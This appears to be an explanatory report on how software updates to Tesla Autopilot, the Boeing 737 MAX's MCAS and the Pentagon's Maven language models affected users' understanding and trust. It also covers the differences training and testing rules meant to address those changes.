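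Tesla's recall announcement shows how one manufacturer described changes to its system. The table compares the announcement's wording, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, with the regulator's account of the same changes in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

| What Tesla announced | What the update did |
|---|---|
| More prominent visual alerts | Enlarged the text of the attention alert and moved it higher on the screen, in two of the models |
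| Simpler engagement and disengagement of Autosteer | Added an option to start Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two, which also changed what happens when the driver overrides the steering |
| Additional checks when the driver engages Autosteer | Increased driver monitoring in the moments after Autopilot starts |
| Eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to stay responsible | Blocked Autopilot for a week after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera |

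The update also demanded more attention from drivers who approached traffic lights and other traffic controls away from highways.

The simpler engagement mentioned in the announcement is the change that matters most to a driver's habits. Under the original two-pull setting, a driver who accidentally overrides the steering by turning the wheel cancels Autosteer but leaves cruise control running. The car keeps its speed, so the driver may not notice that it has stopped steering. With the one-pull option, the same movement cancels both functions and the car slows noticeably, which alerts the driver to take over.

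But Tesla left this option off by default in cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu, and could turn it off again, even while driving. Two cars with the same software version can therefore respond differently to the same movement of the wheel, depending on this setting. A driver used to the slowdown in their own car could miss the loss of steering in a borrowed one.

Tesla gave owners a text summary of the update, but reading it was optional, and Kahn and colleagues note that videos by users suggest the instructions were easy to ignore. The larger alerts and the week-long suspension worked whether or not drivers had read the summary, but drivers could not turn on the one-pull option without knowing about it.

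### Did the remedy work?

The software spread quickly. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), the recall covered 2,031,220 cars. Tesla counted 1,821,966 of them (90%) as remedied in its first-quarter 2024 report and 2,007,492 (99%) in its fourth-quarter 2025 report. These figures don't measure how many drivers understood the changes or used the new option.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. In nine, the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. Six involved a loss of control on a slippery surface. The other five followed an accidental steering override that cancelled Autosteer but left cruise control on, the situation the one-pull option was meant to prevent.

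NHTSA's engineers also compared the warnings before and after the update. With the camera obscured, they found no difference in when the sequence of warnings began. This is worrying for drivers whose camera is blocked, but the warnings may have changed when the camera had a clear view.

Judging whether the remedy failed requires comparing the twenty crashes with how far people drove, because even a recall that prevented half of all such crashes would leave many. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy, and for monthly mileage going back to January 2021. It also asked for counts of the warnings to keep hands on the wheel, broken down in the same way, and for the number of cars with the one-pull option switched on.

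Even with these data, the remedy's effect would be hard to isolate. Once nine cars in ten had the new software, the remaining owners were a small and perhaps unusual group, since some may rarely have driven or connected their cars. Comparing the same cars before and after the recall avoids that problem, but Tesla kept changing the software. It adjusted the sensitivity of the new monitoring after Autopilot starts. It also released separate updates to reduce hydroplaning crashes and high-speed collisions in lanes that force a turn. A fall in crashes after December 2023 could have come from any of these changes.

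NHTSA asked why Tesla had left the two crash-reduction updates out of the recall, how much each had been expected to reduce crashes, and how much each actually had. As of late 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the inquiry, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

Better monitoring may also fail to solve the problem. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies driver assistance, told Fortune (2024) that a driver can face forward with their eyes on the road and still be mentally "a million miles away". A camera can detect a driver looking at a phone, but it records much less evidence that a driver has stopped checking whether the car has detected the vehicle ahead.

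An update that repairs the car's own behaviour is easier to judge. In early 2022, Tesla released software to reduce unexpected braking in its Model 3 and Model Y, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into 695,000 cars that year. The agency closed the inquiry in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The Chinese business news site TMTPost (2026) reports that complaints about the problem fell from 300 when the inquiry opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the closure.

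Such counts are imperfect because drivers may get used to a fault or stop reporting it, but a fall this large is good evidence that unexpected braking became less frequent. Drivers notice when a car brakes for no reason, and some complain, but they are much less likely to notice, let alone report, that they have begun to pay less attention.

### What drivers learn from an updated system

Jimin Kim's dissertation at the University of Iowa examined the drivers' side of the problem directly. Kim (2024), in *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, assessed how well drivers understood an updated system and how confident they said they were in that understanding. (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems.)

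Kim's first study tested whether initial experience of a new system improves a driver's mental model of it. The answer depended on the system:

| Type of system | Understanding after experience | Confidence after experience |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and intervention | No better | Higher |
| Driving control assistance | Better | Not necessarily higher |

A likely reason is that drivers have more chances to observe assistance with driving control than collision warnings. The assistance acts continuously, so a driver can see how it handles each bend or car ahead, whereas warnings are rare. A driver who gets one correct warning learns that the system works, but learns little about when it would fail to warn.

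Many military aids resemble the collision warning in this respect. For instance, after an update to a missile warning aid, a crew might see no warnings for weeks outside a few successful drills. If Kim's result carries over, they would become more confident in the new version without learning more about where it fails, so a supervisor who asked whether they felt ready would get a misleading answer.

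In the second study, Kim examined what drivers carry over from a familiar system to a new one. Shared features were associated with better understanding of the new system, and inconsistent features with difficulty. Similarly, players' scores fell in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game when the aid began making errors in different situations. Kim's finding extends this to people's understanding of a system's purpose, functions and limits, which drivers can partly learn from a manual before making any serious mistakes.

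This suggests that a change notice should concentrate on the inconsistencies. Suppose an old cruise control system brakes for stationary cars at any speed and its replacement does so only below 80 km/h. A list of the new system's features would include braking for stationary cars, which the driver already expects. The driver needs to know that the new system won't do this at higher speeds.

Kim's third study was a task analysis based on the owner's manual. For certain features, Kim identified safety-critical tasks, such as monitoring the surroundings, and the errors a driver might make in them, then recommended safeguards. This kind of analysis can show where errors are possible, but finding out how often they happen would require observing drivers.

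Better understanding may not be enough to change what drivers do, either. For *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'*, Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024) interviewed 103 users of partially automated cars and found that a correct mental model of the system's capabilities and limits did not guarantee proper use. The interviewee quoted in the title knew that they trusted Autopilot too much and added, "I use it too liberally". The interviews were not about updates, but they suggest that some drivers will read in a release note that the system now misses stationary cars at high speed, believe it, and still look at their phones.

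### Which updates need an explanation

Manufacturers release too many updates for drivers to study each one in detail, so researchers at the University of Iowa and Toyota have looked for a way to identify the updates that call for driver education. In *A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates*, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2023) represent a driver assistance system as a network of components and measure the strength of the connections between them, so that they can compare the network before and after an update. One version of the method also includes the driver in the network, so they can see how the driver's place in it changes. They demonstrated the approach on an adaptive cruise control system.

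The method should be good at flagging an update that gives the driver a new task or makes one function depend on another. Tesla's one-pull option is one such change because it links the steering override to the cruise control. The method seems less suited to retraining. If a manufacturer retrains the software that recognises vehicles in camera images, the camera still feeds that software, which still controls the brakes. The network could look identical even though the car now misses trailers it used to detect. A compatibility score for each type of object and road would be more likely to reveal that change.

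The same research programme included two driving simulator studies. Toyota concluded from the programme that drivers do not necessarily need to be taught about updates that require no interaction from them, such as changes to automatic emergency braking, according to *Understanding Your Car's Evolving Technology*, a feature in The St. Louis American promoting the research.

The rule makes sense if drivers treat emergency braking purely as a backup, because they have no controls to relearn and an improvement protects them even if they never hear of it. But people can rely on a system without operating it. A driver who has twice felt the car brake for a pedestrian might watch the pavement less carefully, and would need to know if an update made the system worse at detecting pedestrians in the dark. Kim found that experience with a collision system raised confidence but not understanding, which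 is a reason to take this risk seriously. A safer rule would consider whether drivers depend on the function as well as whether they operate it.

Another question is when to teach drivers. In *Toyota Consumer Education*, the Iowa researchers describe a plan to bring people back for several simulator drives and teach them at different points. Explanations before the first drive might mean little to someone who has not yet seen the system work, while later ones might have to compete with existing habits.

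### How far drivers resemble military operators

Drivers decide how much to use an updated system. They can switch it off, try it on an empty road first or stop using it after one bad experience. This protects cautious drivers, but it also means that the people who use a new version most are often the ones who trust it most, so records of its use may overstate how much drivers in general trust it. A radar crew on duty has to work with whatever version is installed that day. A sudden loss of trust may also harm the crew more than it would harm a driver, who can take over the steering.

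Most drivers also have no instructor. A military organisation can require crews to practise with a new version before they use it, much as airlines give pilots differences training, and can keep operators off duty until they pass. The Autopilot recall is therefore a poor guide to what well-run military training could achieve, but it is more relevant to organisations that send out software with a written summary and consider the job done once it is installed.

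A driver who discovers a new error can warn only family, friends and strangers online, while a military crew can tell the next shift within hours. But a unit can spread a false belief about an aid just as efficiently. The Patriot crews' misplaced trust came largely from instructors and commanders.

Car manufacturers can find errors introduced by an update sooner than most armed forces can, because their fleets are larger. Suppose an update makes a car misjudge one in 500 junctions of a certain type, and each driver passes two of these a day. A single driver would see the error after 250 days on average. Across 100,000 cars, it would occur about 400 times a day, so a manufacturer that collected the right data could find it almost immediately and warn other drivers. A military aid with the same error rate, used at 20 sites with two comparable cases each a day, would make the error about once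 every 12 or 13 days. Someone would also have to recognise the error, which is usually easier at a road junction than on a radar screen.

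## The Boeing 737 MAX: a change that pilots were not told about

Car manufacturers often tell drivers about updates through release notes. In aviation, a regulator decides how much training pilots need before they fly a new version of an aircraft. This process failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing left a new flight control function out of pilots' manuals and training, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew too little about the function to object. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

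### Type ratings and differences training

In the United States, the captain of a large aircraft or a jet needs a type rating, a permanent endorsement on the pilot's certificate for that type of aircraft. One type can include several versions. When a manufacturer develops a new version, a Flight Standardization Board of FAA staff decides whether it needs a separate type rating and how much training pilots of the older version need on the differences.

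The manufacturer chooses a base aircraft that pilots already know and lists how the new version differs from it. For each difference, a table shows whether it affects how the aircraft flies or what pilots must do, and what level of training pilots need. The FAA's current guidance, *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), describes five levels.

| Level | Differences it covers | Minimum training |
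|---|---|---|
| A | Minor ones that pilots can learn by reading | Manual revision, bulletin or handout |
| B | Systems or procedures that need explanation | Lecture, video or computer-based course |
| C | Single systems or tasks that need practice | Interactive trainer for that system |
| D | Linked skills that pilots use together in flight | Device that simulates flying in real time |
| E | Differences so large that only a highly realistic setting will do | Full flight simulator or the aircraft itself; may lead to a separate type rating |

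A second scale from A to E covers the check that follows the training. Level A requires no check at the time.

A change to procedures qualifies for Level A only if it is minor and a pilot who never read about it or forgot it would fly just as safely. A difference that affects neither flight safety nor pilots' knowledge, skills or abilities needs no training level. The training pilots receive therefore depends heavily on who judges a difference to be unimportant, and on what evidence.

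The board can test a proposal for Level A or B with pilots who know the base aircraft but have had no training on the new version. They fly a check in the base aircraft to establish their normal performance, then one in the new version. If they fail, the board uses further tests to compare how the two aircraft handle and to try out the proposed training, including on realistic flights with typical weather and air traffic.

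This is about half of a switchover test, because it has no comparison group of pilots trained only on the new version. It also reveals only the problems that come up during the test flights. If a function misbehaves only when a sensor fails, the test will miss the problem unless someone thinks to include a sensor failure.

### What MCAS did and how it grew

The MAX succeeded the 737 Next Generation (NG). Its engines were larger and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface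 at the tail, without a command from the pilot.

MCAS was a kind of compatibility measure, since it let pilots keep the flying habits they had learned on the older NG. But it relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose down during normal flight. The NG had no MCAS, so its pilots had never had to deal with this failure.

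Boeing first designed MCAS for use in tightening turns at high speed, then extended it to low-speed flight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, described this as a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". It also found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments as the design changed.

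The fullest account of the decisions inside Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its judgements of Boeing and the FAA are harsh, but it draws on internal emails and interviews with the managers involved.

In March 2016, two senior managers approved the redesign that gave MCAS more authority to move the stabiliser at low speed. One of them, the chief project engineer, later told the committee that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. After a test flight that June, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, except that "the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. In both accidents, the pilots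 struggled against MCAS in much the same way.

### Why the manual did not mention it

A draft of the pilots' operating manual described MCAS. Hours after the redesign of MCAS was approved, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove the references to the system from the manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

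The Flight Standardization Board therefore did not fully understand MCAS when it assessed what training pilots needed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the board could not have known its information was incomplete. No formal process required specialists in certification, operations and human factors to agree before Boeing deleted a description from the manual.

Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep training short. In a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, it agreed to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for NG pilots. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million. The chief project engineer described training no higher than Level B as a "design objective".

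This objective affected how Boeing presented MCAS. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function could have "a greater certification and training impact". Employees planned to describe it instead as an addition to the existing speed trim system. In 2014 Boeing announced that NG pilots would not need simulator training, two years before the FAA decided the matter. In 2017 Boeing's chief technical pilot talked at least one airline out of simulator training.

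The FAA did suggest that the many changes between the NG and the MAX might together require more than Level B training, even if no single change did. Boeing replied that its earlier projects offered no precedent for assessing changes together and that FAA guidance did not require it. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA accepted this answer in January 2016. That August, it provisionally approved Level B training. Boeing had planned for up to 16 hours of computer-based training, but the FAA estimated that the approved course would take about two hours.

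Boeing also had a technical argument for saying little about MCAS. FlightGlobal reports that Boeing at first defended the design on the grounds that MCAS needed no action from pilots in normal use, and that if it went wrong, they could disable it with the established procedure for a runaway stabiliser (one that moves when it should not). The argument has some merit, because a manual that gave equal space to every hidden function would make the important ones hard to find. Toyota drew a similar conclusion about car updates that require no interaction from the driver.

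But the argument depends on pilots recognising the failure quickly. In its guidance, the FAA assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA, airlines or pilots. MCAS could also stop moving the stabiliser and then start again, which made the failure harder to recognise than continuous movement.

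### What the pilots knew

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain had never heard of MCAS, so he could hardly have named it as the fault. In the maintenance log, he recorded several warnings but not the stabiliser's movement or the use of the switches that had stopped it.

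The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft, without the third pilot or an adequate record of what had happened. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. The captain had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours and the first officer for more than 4,200, but experience of earlier versions could not have taught them about MCAS.

The pilots may also have wrongly believed that the MAX would warn them when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. A software error had disabled this alert on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. A year after the discovery, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. A pilot who trusted the manual would have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that the sensors agreed.

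After the crash, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser, but neither mentioned MCAS by name. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked about it. In January 2019 it proposed Level A training, under which pilots would only have to read about MCAS. It still maintained that MCAS did "not affect pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". Current FAA guidance uses almost exactly the same terms to describe a difference that needs no training level. On 1 March, the FAA warned Boeing that its revised MCAS software might require more than Level A training.

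Nine days later, MCAS activated four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight after another sensor failed, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off. Airlines had by then received Boeing's description of MCAS, so secrecy alone cannot explain this accident. The captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s, 103 of them on the MAX, but had reportedly not trained in the airline's MAX simulator.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives another example of how a written instruction can fail. After a Helios Airways 737 crashed in 2005, the FAA ordered crews to put on oxygen masks whenever a cabin altitude warning sounded. An FAA inspector was later in the cockpit of a US airline's 737 when the warning sounded, and the crew did not put on their masks. After more such reports, the FAA required crews to discuss the procedure before the first flight of each day.

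Pilots' existing training also had a gap. After pilots cut electrical power to the stabiliser, they have to move it by turning a wheel by hand, and the force needed depends on airspeed. MAX training covered runaway stabilisers, but the review found that it did not specifically teach pilots about these forces or how to recover once the stabiliser was far out of position. Even a pilot who identified the fault correctly might therefore have been unprepared to recover from it.

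### Training before the MAX returned

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order on 18 November 2020. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25* lists six design issues that the FAA had identified for correction, three of which concerned only MCAS. The faults included MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its repeated commands.

Pilots now had to train in a simulator. The trade publication AIN (2020) reported that the FAA's draft requirements called for a full flight simulator session in which each pilot would see MCAS activate during a stall or the approach to one, and practise recovering. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020) notes that the final order also required simulator training to help pilots respond to MCAS failures. Pilots could therefore learn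 how MCAS worked and how it could fail. Each US airline needed FAA approval for its revised training programme before it could fly the MAX again, according to AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020).

Congress passed a certification reform law in December 2020, and the FAA revised its guidance on differences training in September 2025. Several of the revisions address weaknesses that the Joint Authorities Technical Review found.

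| Weakness found in 2019 | Guidance since 2025 |
|---|---|
| The FAA did not require an assessment of the combined effect of many changes | The board should consider changes together, including those made over the aircraft model's whole history |
| The board lacked information about MCAS | Manufacturers should supply data on design changes, including any data behind a judgement that a feature has no effect on pilots |
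| Test pilots and FAA pilots did not represent airline pilots | For airliners with 30 or more seats, test subjects include pilots of varied experience from US and foreign airlines |

Assessing changes together matters most for an aircraft like the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. If each version is compared only with the one before, small differences can add up to a large one without triggering more training. FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that the 2020 law required the change in who takes part in the tests.

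The revised process still begins with the manufacturer's list of differences, and the guidance is not legally binding in its own right. Leaving out a function like MCAS would be harder now, but the board still relies on the manufacturer to describe its product honestly and understand it. In 2016, even the engineer who approved the MCAS redesign did not know some of the most important facts about it.

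### A function that engineers could describe

MCAS was fixed code, not a model that had learned from data. Boeing's engineers could have told pilots in a sentence or two that, in manual flight with the flaps up, the software pushes the nose down if a sensor reports a high angle of attack, even if the sensor is wrong. Developers of a retrained neural network often cannot explain its behavior so briefly.

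The accidents are also weak evidence about trust in a particular aid, because pilots could neither trust nor distrust a function they did not know existed. They may have believed more generally that the MAX would behave like the 737s they already knew, as Boeing's design and marketing encouraged them to. Investigators did not measure that belief, and the pilots also had to cope with multiple alarms and, on Lion Air's aircraft, the effects of faulty maintenance.

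MCAS's errors were also more obvious than those of many aids. Both crews could feel that something was pushing the nose down, although they had little time to work out what it was. An operator may not notice an updated classifier's new errors at all.

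## Wartime model changes: the 30-day rule and the replacement of Claude in Maven

Before airlines fly a new version of an aircraft, the FAA decides what pilots must learn about it. The US military's AI strategy of January 2026 prioritizes speed and aims to have new models in use within a month of their public release. Seven weeks later, just before a war with Iran, the government ordered the military to stop using Claude, a language model built into its targeting software.

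### The 30-day rule

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the strategy in a memo of 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told its Chief Digital and AI Office to agree with suppliers on a delivery schedule that would allow the latest models to enter service within 30 days of public release. Meeting this schedule would be a primary criterion in future purchases.

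The rule sets out what the department must be able to do, but it does not oblige commanders to give every new model to every user. A targeting team could in principle stay on the old version until it had trained on the new one. Other parts of the memo discourage waiting, however. Hegseth told the office to measure how quickly its main projects deploy AI, how much people use AI systems and how those systems affect missions. Future funding would depend mainly on use and mission impact. Heavy use is weak evidence that an aid is good, because operators who overtrust an aid also use it heavily.

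Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers" to rapid fielding. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The memo also calls for modular designs, so that another company can replace part of a system without the main contractor's help. This makes it easier to replace one supplier's model with another's.

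In June, President Trump gave the military and the intelligence agencies similar orders in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). They must make the most advanced models available "without delay" and speed up purchases from several suppliers. The 30-day rule comes from the January memo and does not appear in NSPM-11's public text, although *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes NSPM-11 as requiring deployment within a month.

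The table compares what the two public texts require when a model changes.

| | January strategy memo | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting | No requirement to retest a new model | Calls for rigorous testing in general and orders standard test methods within 120 days, but sets no rule on when to retest |
| Training users | No requirement; the section on talent concerns hiring | Orders a general curriculum on using AI and on its capabilities and limitations |
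| Telling users | No requirement | No requirement, although suppliers must not be able to make material changes without the government's knowledge and approval |

The rule on suppliers would help because it should prevent a company from quietly altering a model that soldiers depend on. But notice of a change goes to the government, and someone would still have to pass it on to the operators. The curriculum could teach operators that language models sometimes invent facts, but a general course is unlikely to cover the fact that the model installed last week misreads a kind of report its predecessor handled well.

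NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting an unintended loss of performance, but the term does not appear again in the public text. Both documents provide for classified annexes, which may contain further requirements.

### Claude in the Iran campaign

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines large amounts of classified data and helps US forces find and rank targets. Users could consult Claude, Anthropic's large language model, from within it. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company cleared for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, and until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them.

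Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who co-wrote *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, told the magazine that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than a system acting on its own. She said it summarised information on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. Kane and Chaudhry describe a larger role, writing that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. The two descriptions are compatible, because a model with no control over weapons can still strongly influence the person who chooses the targets.

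The contract dispute began before the war. The Pentagon wanted four leading AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier restricting lawful uses of a critical tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use and "not operational decision-making", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

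On 27 February, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider (Bloomberg, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). The war began the next day. Claude still remained a key part of the campaign, according to Washington Post sources cited in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. The six months therefore came from a contract dispute, not from an estimate of how long users would need to learn a new model.

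In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products used in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry count 13,000 strikes over 38 days, a period that would have ended in early April. If Stanley's estimate was right, those strikes took place before the replacement began, so the change of model could not have affected their outcomes.

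### Replacing the model and its users' habits

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". Security reviews and connecting the new model to other software would take longer. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take months.

Users had also spent months learning which requests Claude handled badly and which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worried about "a slightly heightened risk of automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine, early in the transition. People might keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Scientific American expected the heaviest users to be the most exposed, because they had built the most customised workflows around the model and knew its weaknesses best.

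That is a prediction of trust carryover made before the switch, not an observation of Maven's users. It fits the results of the assembly-line game. The Pentagon declined to discuss the details of the transition with the magazine.

In the months when Claude was still running, the Pentagon could have measured the problem by giving Claude and its successor the same reports, listing the cases that only Claude got right, and looking for patterns that users needed to know about. Even stored copies of Claude's answers would have been enough to calculate a compatibility score for each kind of task, as long as experts could establish the correct answers.

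On 1 May, the Pentagon increased the number of suppliers authorised to provide advanced AI on its most secret networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. By September, the move of classified AI work off Anthropic was about 90% complete, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

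The legal dispute took longer to settle. According to Deutscher's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026), a court ruled against the Pentagon in late August. Michael explained in September that the government had acted under two laws and that a separate case was before a higher court. Later that month, a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, as Reuters reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

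More of the military's work now depends on Maven. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data. Someone who once used several tools may now do all of that work in Maven. If the same language model supports many of those tasks, replacing it could change where errors occur in all of them on the same day.

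### Why liking a model is not calibrated trust

Michael said the transition had "been great". He said Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked them "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both". These remarks are useful evidence that users did not generally reject the new models, but weak evidence that they know when to rely on them.

Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had an interest in describing the change as a success. He was also comparing new versions of ChatGPT with whatever version of Claude users remembered. Users may have preferred ChatGPT because it was newer, and they might have liked a recent version of Claude just as much.

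Even an accurate survey of preferences would not measure whether users know which answers to check, which matters most here. In the experiment with the ball-collecting agent, satisfaction ratings were not a guide to which group was better at rejecting harmful updates. Users might like a model because it writes more clearly, refuses fewer requests or gives longer answers. None of these qualities helps them decide which answers to check, and clear writing may make a wrong answer more convincing.

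A faster model can make calibration harder, because people do not check targets any faster. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Assuming a careful check of one target takes ten minutes, checking them all requires seven people working around the clock. The book *Project Maven*, cited by Kane and Chaudhry, puts the system's later pace at 5,000 targets in one day. The same checks would then need 35 people, and a team of seven would have only about two minutes per target. These figures do not show how carefully anyone checked targets in Iran.

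To show that trust is calibrated, a study would need to compare the outputs users accept with the outputs that are accurate, separately for each kind of task. Suppose Maven's users accept 95% of a new model's summaries of intercepted messages without checking them. That may be reasonable if 99% of those summaries are accurate, but if only 80% are, the users overtrust the model.

Usage figures can mislead in a similar way. An official told Vincent about refusing to see staff members unless they had run their work through AI at least once. The requirement concerned GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, and was partly meant to make people learn. It would also raise recorded use among people who do not trust the models at all.

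Another official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. People in this position use one supplier's model in the evening and another's the next morning. They could carry expectations from one to the other even if neither model has been officially replaced.

In July 2026, the Pentagon's GenAI.mil task force taught sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Such a course may build skill and confidence, but differences training for Maven would have to show experienced Claude users where the replacements fail. In the remarks that Vincent quotes, Michael mentioned no differences training and no test of whether users had adjusted.

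### What testing rules require after a change

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons before they are fielded, and tests of any changes made after the initial operational test. The armed services must also watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that require further tests.

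Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The military may therefore need new approval to use a weapon against a new kind of target, even if the software is largely the same.

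These rules cover weapons, and the directive expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The table shows how the directive would probably apply to three kinds of AI.

| System | Testing after a change | New senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon that needed senior approval | Required | Required if the change falls outside the earlier approval |
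| Drone that attacks only targets an operator has selected | Required | Not required |
| Language model that helps an analyst rank targets, separate from any weapon | Not required by this directive | Not required |

The third kind of AI can matter as much as the other two, because the directive relies on a person to select the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon, and an aid may already have influenced that person's choice. If a new model ranks targets differently, the operator receives different advice even though the weapon and the operator's formal authority have not changed. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that it is unclear where AI that plans or proposes courses of action falls under the directive, and asks the Pentagon to clarify.

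Operators of weapons get more protection than users of such aids. The directive requires training for each weapon, and controls that give operators "transparent feedback on system status". But its general policy on weapons doesn't expressly require anyone to tell operators that a model has changed. Patriot's history shows that testing an upgrade does little to help crews if the findings never reach their training.

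The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.101* (2024) is a manual for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its stated scope is not limited to weapons, so it seems to cover a decision aid like Maven. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier stages of testing.

Both documents predate the 30-day rule. Operational tests of the Patriot builds took many months, and under the new rule testing, security reviews and installation would all have to fit within 30 days. The Barrier Removal Board could also waive tests that only a departmental manual requires, but not tests required by law.

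NSPM-11 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts that deadline in early September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update. NSPM-11 also set an early October deadline for standard test methods, including methods for checking high-security AI systems while they remain in service. These methods could close much of the gap for decision aids if they specify which changes require a new test, but parts of them may stay classified.

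The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write into law the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That might make the requirement harder to waive. Testing aids after they are changed would usefully supplement such a law, because human judgement about a target is less useful if the person applies it to the wrong cases.

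### The case for updating quickly

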